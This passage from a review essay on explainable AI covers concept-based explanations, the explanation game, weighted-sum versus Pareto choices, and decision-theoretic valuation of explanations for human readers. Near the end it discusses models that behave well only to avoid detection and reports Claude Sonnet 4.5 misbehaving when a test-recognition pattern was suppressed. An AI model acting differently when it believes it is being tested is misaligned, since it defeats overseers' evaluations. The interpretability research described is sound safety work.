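| Probability | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Any number (least understandable) | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become more understandable. Comparing the least and most understandable encodings supports this conclusion when the explanation had to match all the scores. In the indoor-outdoor task, the gap was 0.93 for the least understandable encoding and 4.20 for the most understandable. For individual scenes, the gaps were 2.20 and 4.12.

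The rest of the table is less orderly. In the indoor-outdoor task, probabilities did worse than yes-or-no labels under the stricter loss, although they are supposed to be more faithful and less understandable. When the explanation had to match only the top choice, the least understandable encoding had the largest gap, at 15.08. With probabilities, the looser training target produced a smaller gap than the stricter one.

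These reversals are limited evidence. An explanation trained only to match the network's top choice isn't trained to match the other scores, so a gap in scores is an unfair test of it. The encodings are also not successive simplifications of one another. Human labels can contain information about an image that the network's features lack, so a yes-or-no explanation is not necessarily less accurate. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write that simplifying for interpretability inevitably reduces faithfulness, but UFO's results are too uneven to show that the reduction is inevitable.

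The low gap of 0.93 may also make the least understandable encoding look better than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that a concept with an unrestricted value can carry other information, perhaps even about concepts nobody labelled. In the indoor-outdoor task, the model produces only two scores, which 16 unrestricted numbers can easily encode. An explanation could therefore match the model's outputs partly by encoding those scores in values labelled with names like "bed". L_align discourages this, but how strongly depends on λ₂.

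That makes the choice of λ₂ important. Ramaswamy and colleagues fixed λ₁ at 1, tried six values of λ₂ from 0.005 to 1, and kept the one whose explanation best reproduced the model on a separate set of validation images. The λs are therefore tuned for fidelity and do not measure how much accuracy any reader would give up for an easier explanation. They also do not weigh accuracy against ease, because L_align concerns whether the concepts match their names, and the designer sets the explanation's ease beforehand by choosing the encoding and K.

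Ramaswamy and colleagues also did not test whether people understood the explanations. They relied on earlier research to claim that people can reason with only a few concepts and find yes-or-no values easier. This omission is common in the field. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) criticizes an earlier method that had improved faithfulness for the same omission.

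The most surprising result is that the explanation's content depended heavily on the settings. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each scene under all six combinations of encoding and training target. The median overlap between two combinations was one concept for individual scenes and for groups, and two for the indoor-outdoor task. This may be partly because they drew up a separate list of candidate concepts for each encoding, but that cannot explain differences within one encoding. With yes-or-no labels, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the explanation had to match all the scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the top choice.

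An earlier method, IBD, has a similar objective but does not let a concept count against a scene. Its top concepts for "bedroom" were headboard, pillow and eiderdown, while the comparable UFO explanation listed grandstand, coffee maker and doorframe. Most people would find IBD's list easier to understand, but both lists have the same encoding, so they are equally understandable by UFO's definition.

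### The explanation game

In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi measure ease of understanding by what a reader learns, and add a third score for how useful the explanation is to that reader. The reader, Alice, wants to know why a model gave a certain output. Bob wants to help her and can run the model on as many cases as he likes.

Alice first states which other output she had expected or wanted, and how detailed the explanation should be. For a model that reads handwritten digits, she might want to hear about curves and edges but not individual pixels. She also lists the actions she is considering, the possible causes of the output, and her probabilities and utilities. Each round then goes as follows:

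1. Bob translates the model's inputs and outputs into terms at Alice's level of detail.
2. He queries the model and trains a simpler model, g, on its answers.
3. Alice asks what would happen if some input were different, and Bob answers from g, reporting how often g errs.
4. After many such questions, Alice has built her own model, h, of how g behaves.
5. She updates her probabilities for the possible causes and works out the expected utility of her best action.

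An explanation is accurate if g makes few errors about the original model, simple if h makes few errors about g, and relevant if the expected utility in the last step is high. Because simplicity is based on Alice's errors about g rather than about the original model, it measures her understanding separately from Bob's accuracy.

In the lender example, suppose that customers who fail to understand an explanation guess its answer with even odds. The chances of understanding assumed earlier (95%, 80% and 40%) then give these error rates:

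| Explanation | Its errors about the model | Customer's errors about it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 18.75% | 2.5% |
| Two-of-three rule | 6.25% | 10% |
| Full points table | 0% | 30% |

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The undominated explanations form the Pareto frontier. Leaving relevance aside, all three of the lender's explanations are on it, because each gain in accuracy makes the explanation less simple. Watson and Floridi let Alice set a limit for each score. If she accepts at most 10% errors in the explanation and 15% in her understanding of it, only the two-of-three rule qualifies. If she lowers the first limit to 5%, no explanation qualifies, and she must relax a limit or start another round with different inputs.

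They illustrate relevance with a bank that approves only applicants who are white or wealthy. The bank refuses Alice, who is black and poor. It could give her finances or her race as the reason. Treated as a rule, either explanation is wrong about one of the four kinds of applicant, and both are easy to understand. Alice is deciding whether to sue. Suing has a utility of 5 if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, and not suing has a utility of 0. At first she gives each cause a probability of one half.

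If the bank blames Alice's finances, the probability she assigns to wealth being the reason rises to 0.9. The expected utility of suing is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the bank blames race, the expected utility of suing is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4. The second explanation therefore dominates the first. Watson and Floridi say that the first "eclipses" the fact Alice needed, and that methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot detect this because they do not account for her interests.

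The example makes a strong case for considering the reader's purpose, but the measure of relevance is flawed. Before hearing any explanation, Alice expects 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2 from suing. The explanation about her finances lowers this to 0, so it scores worse than no explanation. Yet if wealth had been the only cause, that explanation would have saved her from a lawsuit she would lose. The measure rewards good news because it scores an explanation by how well off the reader expects to be after hearing it. In this case, a better explanation was also available on accuracy alone. "We refuse people who are neither white nor wealthy" makes no errors and is barely harder to understand.

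*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) applies the same idea to feature scores like SHAP's. It adds a rationality axiom to the usual ones. This axiom requires the comparison cases to be those that maximize the agent's expected reward. The paper proves that only one way of assigning scores satisfies all the axioms.

### What the game guarantees

Watson and Floridi argue that each round converges on the Pareto frontier with probability one if three conditions hold. The families from which Bob and Alice draw their models must have finite VC dimension, meaning that each family can label only a limited number of cases in every possible way. The what-if questions must have unique answers. Alice must update her probabilities correctly and maximise expected utility. The first two conditions make the measured errors approach the true ones as the number of queries grows, and the third ensures that Alice's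 best action is well defined.

This guarantee is modest because the frontier contains only the best explanations available in the terms Bob chose at the start. Those terms may be bad, and the whole frontier may fall outside Alice's limits. Watson and Floridi also show that the game runs in polynomial time (the time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem) if each of its steps does, but the search for good terms may not. Just choosing which inputs to mention gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities for the lender and more than 10³⁰ for a model with 100 inputs. Watson and Floridi conclude that how to narrow the search depends on the context.

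They reply to several objections. The most obvious is that the game expects too much of Alice, since someone with exact probabilities and utilities who never makes a mistake would hardly need Bob. They answer that idealisations are useful throughout science, that she can start with rough inputs and refine them between rounds, and that "Alice" can be a team of people with software. These answers fit auditors, but they don't help with the customer in a hurry, who is one person with no software and whose limitations are the reason for simplifying.

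Another objection is that if simplicity and relevance depend on Alice, any judgment of an explanation is as good as any other. Watson and Floridi reply that once her inputs are fixed, it is a matter of fact how any two explanations compare on each score. This answers the charge of relativism, but it leaves three separate rankings, and for any two explanations on the frontier, each is better than the other on at least one score.

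They also respond to Rudin's argument that opaque models are unnecessary. She reasons that when many models predict about equally well, at least one is probably interpretable. They object that nothing guarantees this, and cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that an algorithm that does well on one class of problems must do badly on another. The theorem is weak support because it covers all conceivable problems, and the ones people care about may be unusually simple. They also reply that companies would keep even an interpretable model secret. That is a good reason to develop explanations that outsiders can produce, but it does not show that accurate models have to be opaque.

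Some critics see a double standard in demanding explanations from algorithms when people are bad at explaining themselves. Watson and Floridi think this difference between people and algorithms is an opportunity, since the right tools could identify the true reasons behind an algorithm's decision. The tools can do this only to the extent that their explanations are faithful to the algorithm.

### Choosing with a weighted sum

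The explanation game produces a set of options, and someone still has to choose among them. Watson and Floridi treat the scores equally but suggest that it would be easy to give them different weights. For the lender, the simplest such score is

S = w × fidelity + (1 − w) × comprehension,

where comprehension is the reader's chance of understanding the explanation and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fidelity. For the customer with time to read, the scores are:

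| w | One-sign rule | Two-of-three rule | Full points table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.700 |
| 0.7 | 0.854 | 0.896 | 0.820 |
| 0.9 | 0.826 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

Each switching point depends on how much fidelity a step gains and how much comprehension it loses. Moving from the one-sign rule to the two-of-three rule gains 12.5 points of fidelity and loses 15 points of comprehension. This raises the score when a point of fidelity is worth more than 15 / 12.5 = 1.2 points of comprehension. In the score, a point of fidelity is worth w / (1 − w) points of comprehension, so w must be above about 0.545. Moving on to the full table gains only 6.25 points of fidelity and loses 40 points of comprehension, so a point of fidelity must be worth more than 6.4 points of comprehension, and w must be above about 0.865.

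The best explanation for a given weight can depend on the reader. At w = 0.5, the customer should get the one-sign rule, but the auditor should get the full table because the auditor loses little comprehension at either step.

### An option that no weight selects

Suppose the customer's chance of understanding the two-of-three rule is 0.55 instead of 0.80. The rule still has higher fidelity than the one-sign rule and is easier to understand than the full table, so neither dominates it. But it scores higher than the one-sign rule only if w is above 0.762, and higher than the full table only if w is below 0.706, so no weight gives it the best score. The one-sign rule scores best when w is below about 0.746, and the full table scores best when w is above that.

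This is a general property of weighted sums. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the two relevant theorems. If all the weights are positive, the option with the best score is always undominated. The converse, that every undominated option scores best under some set of weights, depends on a convexity condition, which roughly means that the frontier must not bend inwards. A short list of separate options often fails this condition. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for undominated options that no weights can select. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), if a frontier bends inwards throughout, weighted sums can select only its extremes, as happens here.

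A researcher who tried every weight and recorded the highest-scoring explanation each time would conclude that the lender had only two explanations worth considering. The same could happen to anyone who looks for compromises by adjusting the penalty in an objective like LIME's.

A weighted sum cannot represent a lender's wish to treat customers alike or to avoid both extremes, and either wish is a reason to prefer the two-of-three rule. If only average fidelity and comprehension matter, the lender loses nothing by ignoring that rule, because a mixture of the other two explanations does better. Sending the one-sign rule to a random third of customers and the full table to the rest would give the same average fidelity as the two-of-three rule, 93.75%, and raise average comprehension from 55% to 58.3%. But two thirds of customers would get a table that they have only a 40% chance of understanding,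 and the others would get a rule that is wrong about six of the 32 possible applicants.

Other methods can select the two-of-three rule. One is to set a minimum for one quality and maximise the other. If the lender requires at least 90% fidelity and then maximises comprehension, it chooses the two-of-three rule. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes this method as generally more robust than weighting when the frontier has this shape.

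Another is the weighted Chebyshev method. It measures how far each option falls short of the best available value on each quality, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and takes the larger result as the option's score. The lowest score wins. With a weight of 0.8 on fidelity and 0.2 on comprehension, the one-sign rule scores 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.15 and the full table scores 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. The two-of-three rule has weighted shortfalls of 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05 on fidelity and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 on comprehension, so it scores 0.08 and wins. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), a tutorial, notes that this method can find every undominated option whatever the frontier's shape, but may also return a dominated one.

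### Units and additivity

The lender's scores for fidelity and comprehension both run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, so w = 0.5 isn't neutral and the result depends on how each score is scaled. A rule that approves everyone would match the model in half of all cases, so a designer might reasonably count 50% fidelity as 0 and 100% as 1. The three explanations would then have fidelities of 0.625, 0.875 and 1. With comprehension back at its original values and w still at 0.5, the customer's best explanation changes from the one-sign rule to the two-of-three rule, even though the explanations and the customer are the same.

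Weighted sums of this kind usually require the designer to put every quality on a common scale first, as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) does. One common way is to give the worst available option 0 on each quality and the best 1, so the scale depends on which options are being considered. With the lender's three explanations and w = 0.4, the two-of-three rule beats the one-sign rule for the customer by 0.703 to 0.600. Adding the useless explanation "the model approves everyone", which every customer would understand, widens the range on both qualities. The new explanation does not win, but the one-sign rule now beats the two-of-three rule by 0.800 to 0.750.

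A weight therefore has no meaning apart from the scales used to measure fidelity and comprehension. The lender has to decide how many points of comprehension it would give up for one point of fidelity, and it can hardly do that without knowing what the customer will use the explanation for.

Even with the right weights, adding the scores assumes that a gain in one is worth the same whatever the level of the other. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* describes the weighted sum as fully compensatory, since a gain on one quality can make up for a loss on another. For the customer in a hurry, with w = 0.9, the one-sign rule scores 0.826, the two-of-three rule 0.894 and the full points table 0.910. The table scores highest even though nine out of ten such customers would not understand it, because the sum counts its fidelity in full, including for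 readers who cannot follow the explanation and so get no use from that fidelity.

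## Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

A designer who starts from what the reader will do with an explanation arrives at a different formula from a weighted sum.

### A score derived from a task

Suppose a reader has to predict whether the lender will refuse a particular applicant. With probability c, the reader understands the explanation and follows it, which gives the right answer with probability f, the explanation's fidelity. Otherwise the reader guesses and is right half the time, since the model refuses exactly half of the 32 possible applicants. The reader's expected accuracy is

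c × f + (1 − c) / 2.

For the customer with the two-of-three rule, this is 0.80 × 0.9375 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.85. With the chances of understanding assumed earlier, the formula gives:

| Explanation | Auditor | Customer | Hurried customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Two-of-three rule | 0.929 | 0.850 | 0.719 |
| Full points table | 0.975 | 0.700 | 0.550 |

The best explanation is different for each reader. The auditor should get the full table, the customer should get the two-of-three rule, and the hurried customer should get the one-sign rule.

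The same formula can be written as ½ + c × (f − ½). The second term is the reader's gain over guessing, and it multiplies the two qualities instead of adding them. The gain is zero when nobody understands the explanation, however faithful it is, and also when a perfectly clear explanation, such as "the model approves everyone", matches the model only half the time. Adding that clear explanation to the list could change the winner under a weighted sum, but here it scores 0.5 for every reader and doesn't change the other scores.

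The designer also doesn't have to choose weights, because the task determines them. One more point of fidelity raises accuracy by c points, and one more point of comprehension raises it by f − ½ points. For the hurried customer with the full table, a point of comprehension raises accuracy five times as much as a point of fidelity. By the same formula, the table would lead to more accurate decisions than the two-of-three rule for the ordinary customer if the chance of understanding it rose from 40% to more than 70%.

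A different task can change the result. Suppose a customer is deciding whether to apply. Getting the loan has a utility of 1, a refusal has a utility of −4 because it stays on the customer's credit record, and not applying has a utility of 0. A customer who does not understand the explanation should stay away, since even odds of approval give an expected utility of −1.5. The one-sign rule predicts approval for 16 of the possible applicants, but the model refuses 3 of them. Averaged over all 32, a customer who understands the rule can expect (13 × 1 − 3 × 4) / 32 = 0.031. The two-of-three rule wrongly encourages only one applicant, which gives 0.344, and the full table gives 0.5. Multiplying by the chance of understanding gives:

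| Explanation | Customer | Hurried customer |
|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Two-of-three rule | 0.275 | 0.172 |
| Full points table | 0.200 | 0.050 |

The hurried customer now does best with the two-of-three rule. Fidelity weights both kinds of error equally, but for this decision false encouragement is four times as bad as a missed loan.

Both calculations assume that people either understand an explanation completely or know that they don't, but the overconfident readers in Xuan and colleagues' experiment didn't realize that their understanding was incomplete. A reader who misunderstands the table and confidently applies the wrong rule could do worse than by guessing. If such readers were right only 40% of the time, the ordinary customer's accuracy with the table would fall from 0.70 to 0.64.

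### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues developed a general method of this kind and presented a revised version at a machine learning conference in 2026. The evaluator first specifies a decision problem, including the joint probabilities of the signals and the states. The next step is to calculate how well an ideal agent would do. This agent knows all those probabilities, draws every inference they allow and always picks the best action. Its expected utility after seeing a signal V is the rational benchmark,

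R(V) = Σ p(v) × max over a of [ Σ p(s | v) × u(a, s) ],

where the first sum runs over the possible values of the signal and the second over the states. For each value v, the agent updates its probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The benchmark averages the results.

Let X be the features of the case, such as a patient's scan. Guo and colleagues define three values:

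- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), the ideal agent's gain from seeing the features instead of knowing only how common each state is.
- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H), where H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information in the features those decisions do not already contain.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual expected utility when they receive the explanation, which researchers can estimate by giving it to a random half of participants.

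R(H) measures how well the ideal agent scores when it sees only the human decisions, rather than how well the humans score. If physicians order biopsies too readily, the ideal agent knows how often their orders are justified and adjusts for this. The benchmark therefore counts the information in people's decisions even when they use it badly.

An example with invented numbers shows how the values are related in the biopsy problem. As before, a biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not ordering one has a utility of 0.5. Of 100 patients, 45 have the disease. The scan is suspicious for 50 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, and clear for the other 50, 5 of whom have it. Physicians misread one in seven scans of each kind. They also see a model's risk score, which does not change their decisions. An explanation of the score halves their rate of misreading.

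| Who decides, and with what information | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Ideal agent, disease rate only | 0.500 |
| Physicians without the explanation | 0.600 |
| Physicians with the explanation | 0.625 |
| Ideal agent with the scan | 0.650 |

With only the disease rate, the ideal agent orders no biopsies, because 0.45 is less than 0.5. With the scan, it orders them for the 50 suspicious cases and gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The theoretic value is therefore 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. If the ideal agent saw only the physicians' decisions, it would follow them and get 0.60, so the human-complementary value is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. The behavioural value is 0.025, which is small but is half of what any explanation could have achieved with these physicians and scans.

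Guo and colleagues tried the biopsy problem on a public collection of chest scans, with heart dysfunction as the disease and blood tests to establish who had it. The scans had a human-complementary value of about 0.12. Feature scores from LIME and SHAP, and examples of similar patients, added little to the human decisions when the ideal agent saw them without the scan. If these explanations help physicians, they must do so mostly by helping them get more information from the scan itself. However, the researchers used a set of rules to infer the human decisions from radiologists' written reports, and nobody in the demonstration decided on a biopsy, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of what physicians need.

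People may also know something the features leave out, such as what a patient told them. Guo and colleagues check for this by giving the ideal agent the human decisions as well as the features. If its score rises, they use the higher score as the ceiling.

Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends calculating the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and running an experiment with explanations only if both are high. This order could save researchers from testing an explanation on a task where none could help. But it requires a good estimate of the best achievable performance, which is hard to get when every scan or text is unique, because an ideal agent fitted to such data could memorise the right answer for each case. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the agent does about as well on cases held back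 from the fitting. But grouping discards detail, so someone who sees the original scans could in principle do better than the estimate.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from most explanations

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation at all, only on the features. Guo and colleagues justify this with a short proposition. Suppose the ideal agent already sees a case's features x and the model's output ŷ, and a fixed procedure computes the explanation z from those two. Then showing the agent z cannot improve its decisions. The proof compares the two situations in both directions:

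1. The agent knows the joint probabilities of everything it might see, so it knows which explanation goes with each pair of x and ŷ.
2. Take any strategy for choosing actions after seeing x, ŷ and z. An agent that sees only x and ŷ can work out z and then take the same action. It therefore does at least as well without the explanation as with it.
3. An agent that does receive z can ignore it, so it does at least as well with the explanation as without it.
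4. The two benchmarks are therefore equal, and the explanation adds nothing.

A method such as LIME also draws random samples, so its explanation can vary for the same case. This makes no difference as long as the randomness is independent of the state, because the agent could draw its own random numbers and get an equally good substitute for z.

The proposition is a special case of a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding random noise or discarding detail, without knowing anything more about the state. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that garbling a signal cannot raise expected utility in any decision problem. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first.

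In the umbrella example, acting on the forecast gives the walker an expected utility of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8, compared with 5 without it, so the forecast is worth 0.8. Suppose the walker instead hears the forecast from a friend who reports the opposite a quarter of the time. The friend reports a dry forecast on 45 days in 100, and it rains on 21 of them. Leaving the umbrella at home on those days is still slightly better than taking it, but the walker's overall expected utility is only 5.15. Garbling reduces the value of the information from 0.8 to 0.15. Someone who has already seen the forecast would learn nothing more about the weather from the friend.

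This result applies to an ideal agent, which knows far more than any reader. In the lender's prediction task, the agent would know the model's decision for every combination of signs before it saw any explanation. Even the full points table would be worthless to it, although the table gives an ordinary customer exactly the information they need. The result therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless to people, though Hullman suggests that it may be why some researchers think they are.

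### How explanations help bounded agents

An explanation computed from the features and the output can therefore help only because the reader has limitations. Likewise, if every reader understood everything, c in the lender formula would be 1, expected accuracy would equal fidelity, and everyone should get the full table. The trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility arises only for bounded agents, who cannot draw every inference or do not always choose the best action.

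Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect agent. A misinformed agent gets less information from a case than it contains. In Blackwell's terms, this agent acts on a garbling, or noisy version, of the features. The physicians who misread one scan in seven are misinformed agents, and their mistakes lower their expected utility by 0.05. An explanation helps them if they can draw the right conclusion from it more easily than from the scan. A heat map might do this by pointing to a shadow that they would have overlooked but the ideal agent would have seen.

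A misoptimising agent has the right probabilities but does not reliably act on them, perhaps for lack of time. Guo and colleagues model this agent with the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the action's expected utility. Suppose a physician has to say whether a patient has a disease, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The physician knows the chance of disease is 80%, so "yes" has an expected utility of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2. Under the softmax rule, the physician says "yes" only about 65% of the time and has an expected accuracy of about 59%.

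An explanation can help this physician judge whether to rely on the model. Suppose the model's answer is "yes", and the explanation shows the physician that this answer has an 80% chance of being right. In Guo and colleagues' example of a strategy, the physician follows the model 80% of the time and otherwise makes the same unreliable choice as before. The physician now says "yes" about 93% of the time, and expected accuracy rises to about 76%, close to the maximum of 80%. The explanation improves the decision by helping the physician use information they already had, without adding any about the patient.

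Both kinds of agent compare the explanation with their own understanding of the problem. Guo and colleagues point out that someone with no such understanding cannot do this. For example, a person who knows nothing about scans, diseases or the model's record cannot tell whether a highlighted shadow is a good reason for the diagnosis. The explanation would have to give this person direct evidence about the state, such as the chance that the prediction is correct.

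These accounts show how explanations could help, but they do not predict which ones will. The size of the benefit depends on how much noise the misinformed agent faces and how unreliable the misoptimising agent's choices are. Researchers have to measure both in actual readers. The chance of understanding in the lender formula is a rough stand-in for these unknowns.

### Two user studies and a simulated audit

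Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from two earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. LIME heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 0.10 (10 percentage points), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.13. Showing two similar reviews raised it by 0.08, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.11. (Highlighting random words helped too, which complicates any claim that the heat maps worked by being faithful.)

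The benchmarks suggest why there was room for improvement. An ideal agent using only participants' unaided judgments could gain just about a fifth of the value available in the reviews. The heat maps and examples could provide 26% to 39% of the value those judgments missed, even if the agent could not see the reviews. The published figures imply that an ideal agent could detect deceptive reviews almost perfectly, but this ceiling was estimated from groups of similar texts and may be optimistic.

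In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. They saw explanations of the model's preferred answer, explanations of both possible answers, an adaptive mixture of those two, or explanations by human experts. Compared with seeing no explanation, accuracy changed as follows (with 95% intervals):

| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
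|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Both answers | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Adaptive | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Expert | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

The effects were all close to zero, and explaining both answers slightly reduced accuracy on the beer reviews. Guo and colleagues found that almost none of the explanations contained useful information that was missing from people's unaided decisions. Most people can already tell whether a review is favourable. Without the benchmarks, a researcher might blame the design of the explanations. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers who had run their checks first would have expected the near-zero effects.

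That is plausible, but Guo and colleagues already knew the results of both experiments. Two experiments are also too few to establish that the human-complementary value predicts whether explanations will help. A better test would be to calculate this value for many new tasks, publish the predictions and then run the experiments.

The third demonstration was an audit of language models. Guo and colleagues trained two models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. The auditor saw a prompt, a model's response and descriptions of up to five features that a sparse autoencoder had identified as important, and had to decide which kind of comments the model had been trained on. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human auditors.

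| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The ideal agent got nearly all its benefit from the first three features. The simulated auditor kept improving with the fourth and fifth but remained far below the ceiling. A bounded agent can therefore benefit from detail that an ideal agent would find redundant, so the shortest sufficient explanation is not always the most useful.

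This result may not apply to people, who might find five features confusing. Qwen3-14B had also written the feature descriptions it was reading. The decision problem was not fully specified either. The auditor was told to judge whether the model was toxic or harmful, but was scored on whether the model's training data had included toxic comments, and it was not told how common such models were. Hullman and colleagues had criticised most experiments on human decisions for the same kind of omission. Qwen3-14B was also told to act as a security analyst only when it was given features, but a single feature had zero effect, which suggests that this difference mattered little.

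### The wider record of human–AI decisions

Guo and colleagues cite a much larger body of evidence that explanations rarely improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The 106 experiments, from 74 papers, yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several conditions or measures.

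They express each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

This evidence against explanations is weaker than it appears, because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If explanations helped in some experiments and hurt in others, the effects could average out to zero. Measuring the behavioural value requires comparing, within one experiment, people who saw the predictions with the explanation and people who saw the same predictions without it.

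When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This fits the claim that readers need some understanding of their own to check an explanation against.

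*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* gives a more direct reason to think so. It reanalyzed the same 74 papers, looking at whether participants found out if their decisions had been correct. Explanations combined with this feedback were associated with better performance than either people or AI achieved alone, while explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance. Feedback gives people a chance to learn when the AI's reasons are good. The pattern is tentative because it again comes from comparing different experiments, and the paper calls for new experiments that vary the feedback directly.

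Results for generative AI are somewhat more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, few of which had been in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but for the 171 effects with data on AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the improvement over people alone was significantly larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

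That finding does not separate the explanation's effect from the effect of the AI's answer, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. The analysis also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses for future experiments. Together, the two analyses rule out the general claim that explanations improve decisions, but explanations may still help substantially for particular tasks and readers.

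### Decision theory and interpretability research

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have begun to ask whether their work should also be tested on practical tasks. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on which success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe.

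The team had spent much of 2024 improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders, but could not say how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, they had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly propose judging research by whether it changes people's decisions. They grade research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action, though they accept that exploratory work also has value.

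In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman agrees with the aim but thinks both proposals are too vague about what counts as a concrete task. For example, "Detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe many different tasks. Unless researchers specify the full decision problem, a disappointing result could mean either that the technique failed or that the task left no room for improvement.

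She also recommends asking participants for a probability as well as a decision, and rewarding them so that it is in their interest to report the probability honestly. This would distinguish the two kinds of bounded agent. An auditor who gives poor probabilities has not extracted the information from the explanation, and a clearer one might help. An auditor who gives good probabilities but flags the wrong models needs help making the decision.

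Hullman also argues that changing the explanation technique cannot raise the maximum achievable performance, because a technique can at most extract what is already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. This is true of explanations computed from inputs and outputs alone, but a network's internal steps can contain information that its behaviour does not. The two lenders introduced earlier make the same decision in all 32 cases, although only the first adds up points. Suppose an engineer has to decide which lender's software has a threshold to adjust. An ideal agent that had seen every input and output of both systems would have only an even chance of being right. With an accurate account of the internal steps, it would be certain to be right. The proposition still holds if the internal steps count as part of the features, but then the maximum must also be calculated with those steps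 included.

The best reply to the demand for concrete tasks rests on this gap. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the attempt to understand networks completely, partly because external behaviour may not distinguish between rival hypotheses about a model. An honest model and one that behaves well only to avoid detection could give the same answers. The post compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and studying mechanisms to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once.

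Nanda and colleagues' own leading example is evidence that internal information matters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on a set of existing tests, but it misbehaved in about 8% of cases when researchers suppressed an internal pattern connected with recognising tests. The researchers did not need a complete account of the network to discover this, so the example supports looking inside a model for a definite purpose more than it supports the ambitious programme.

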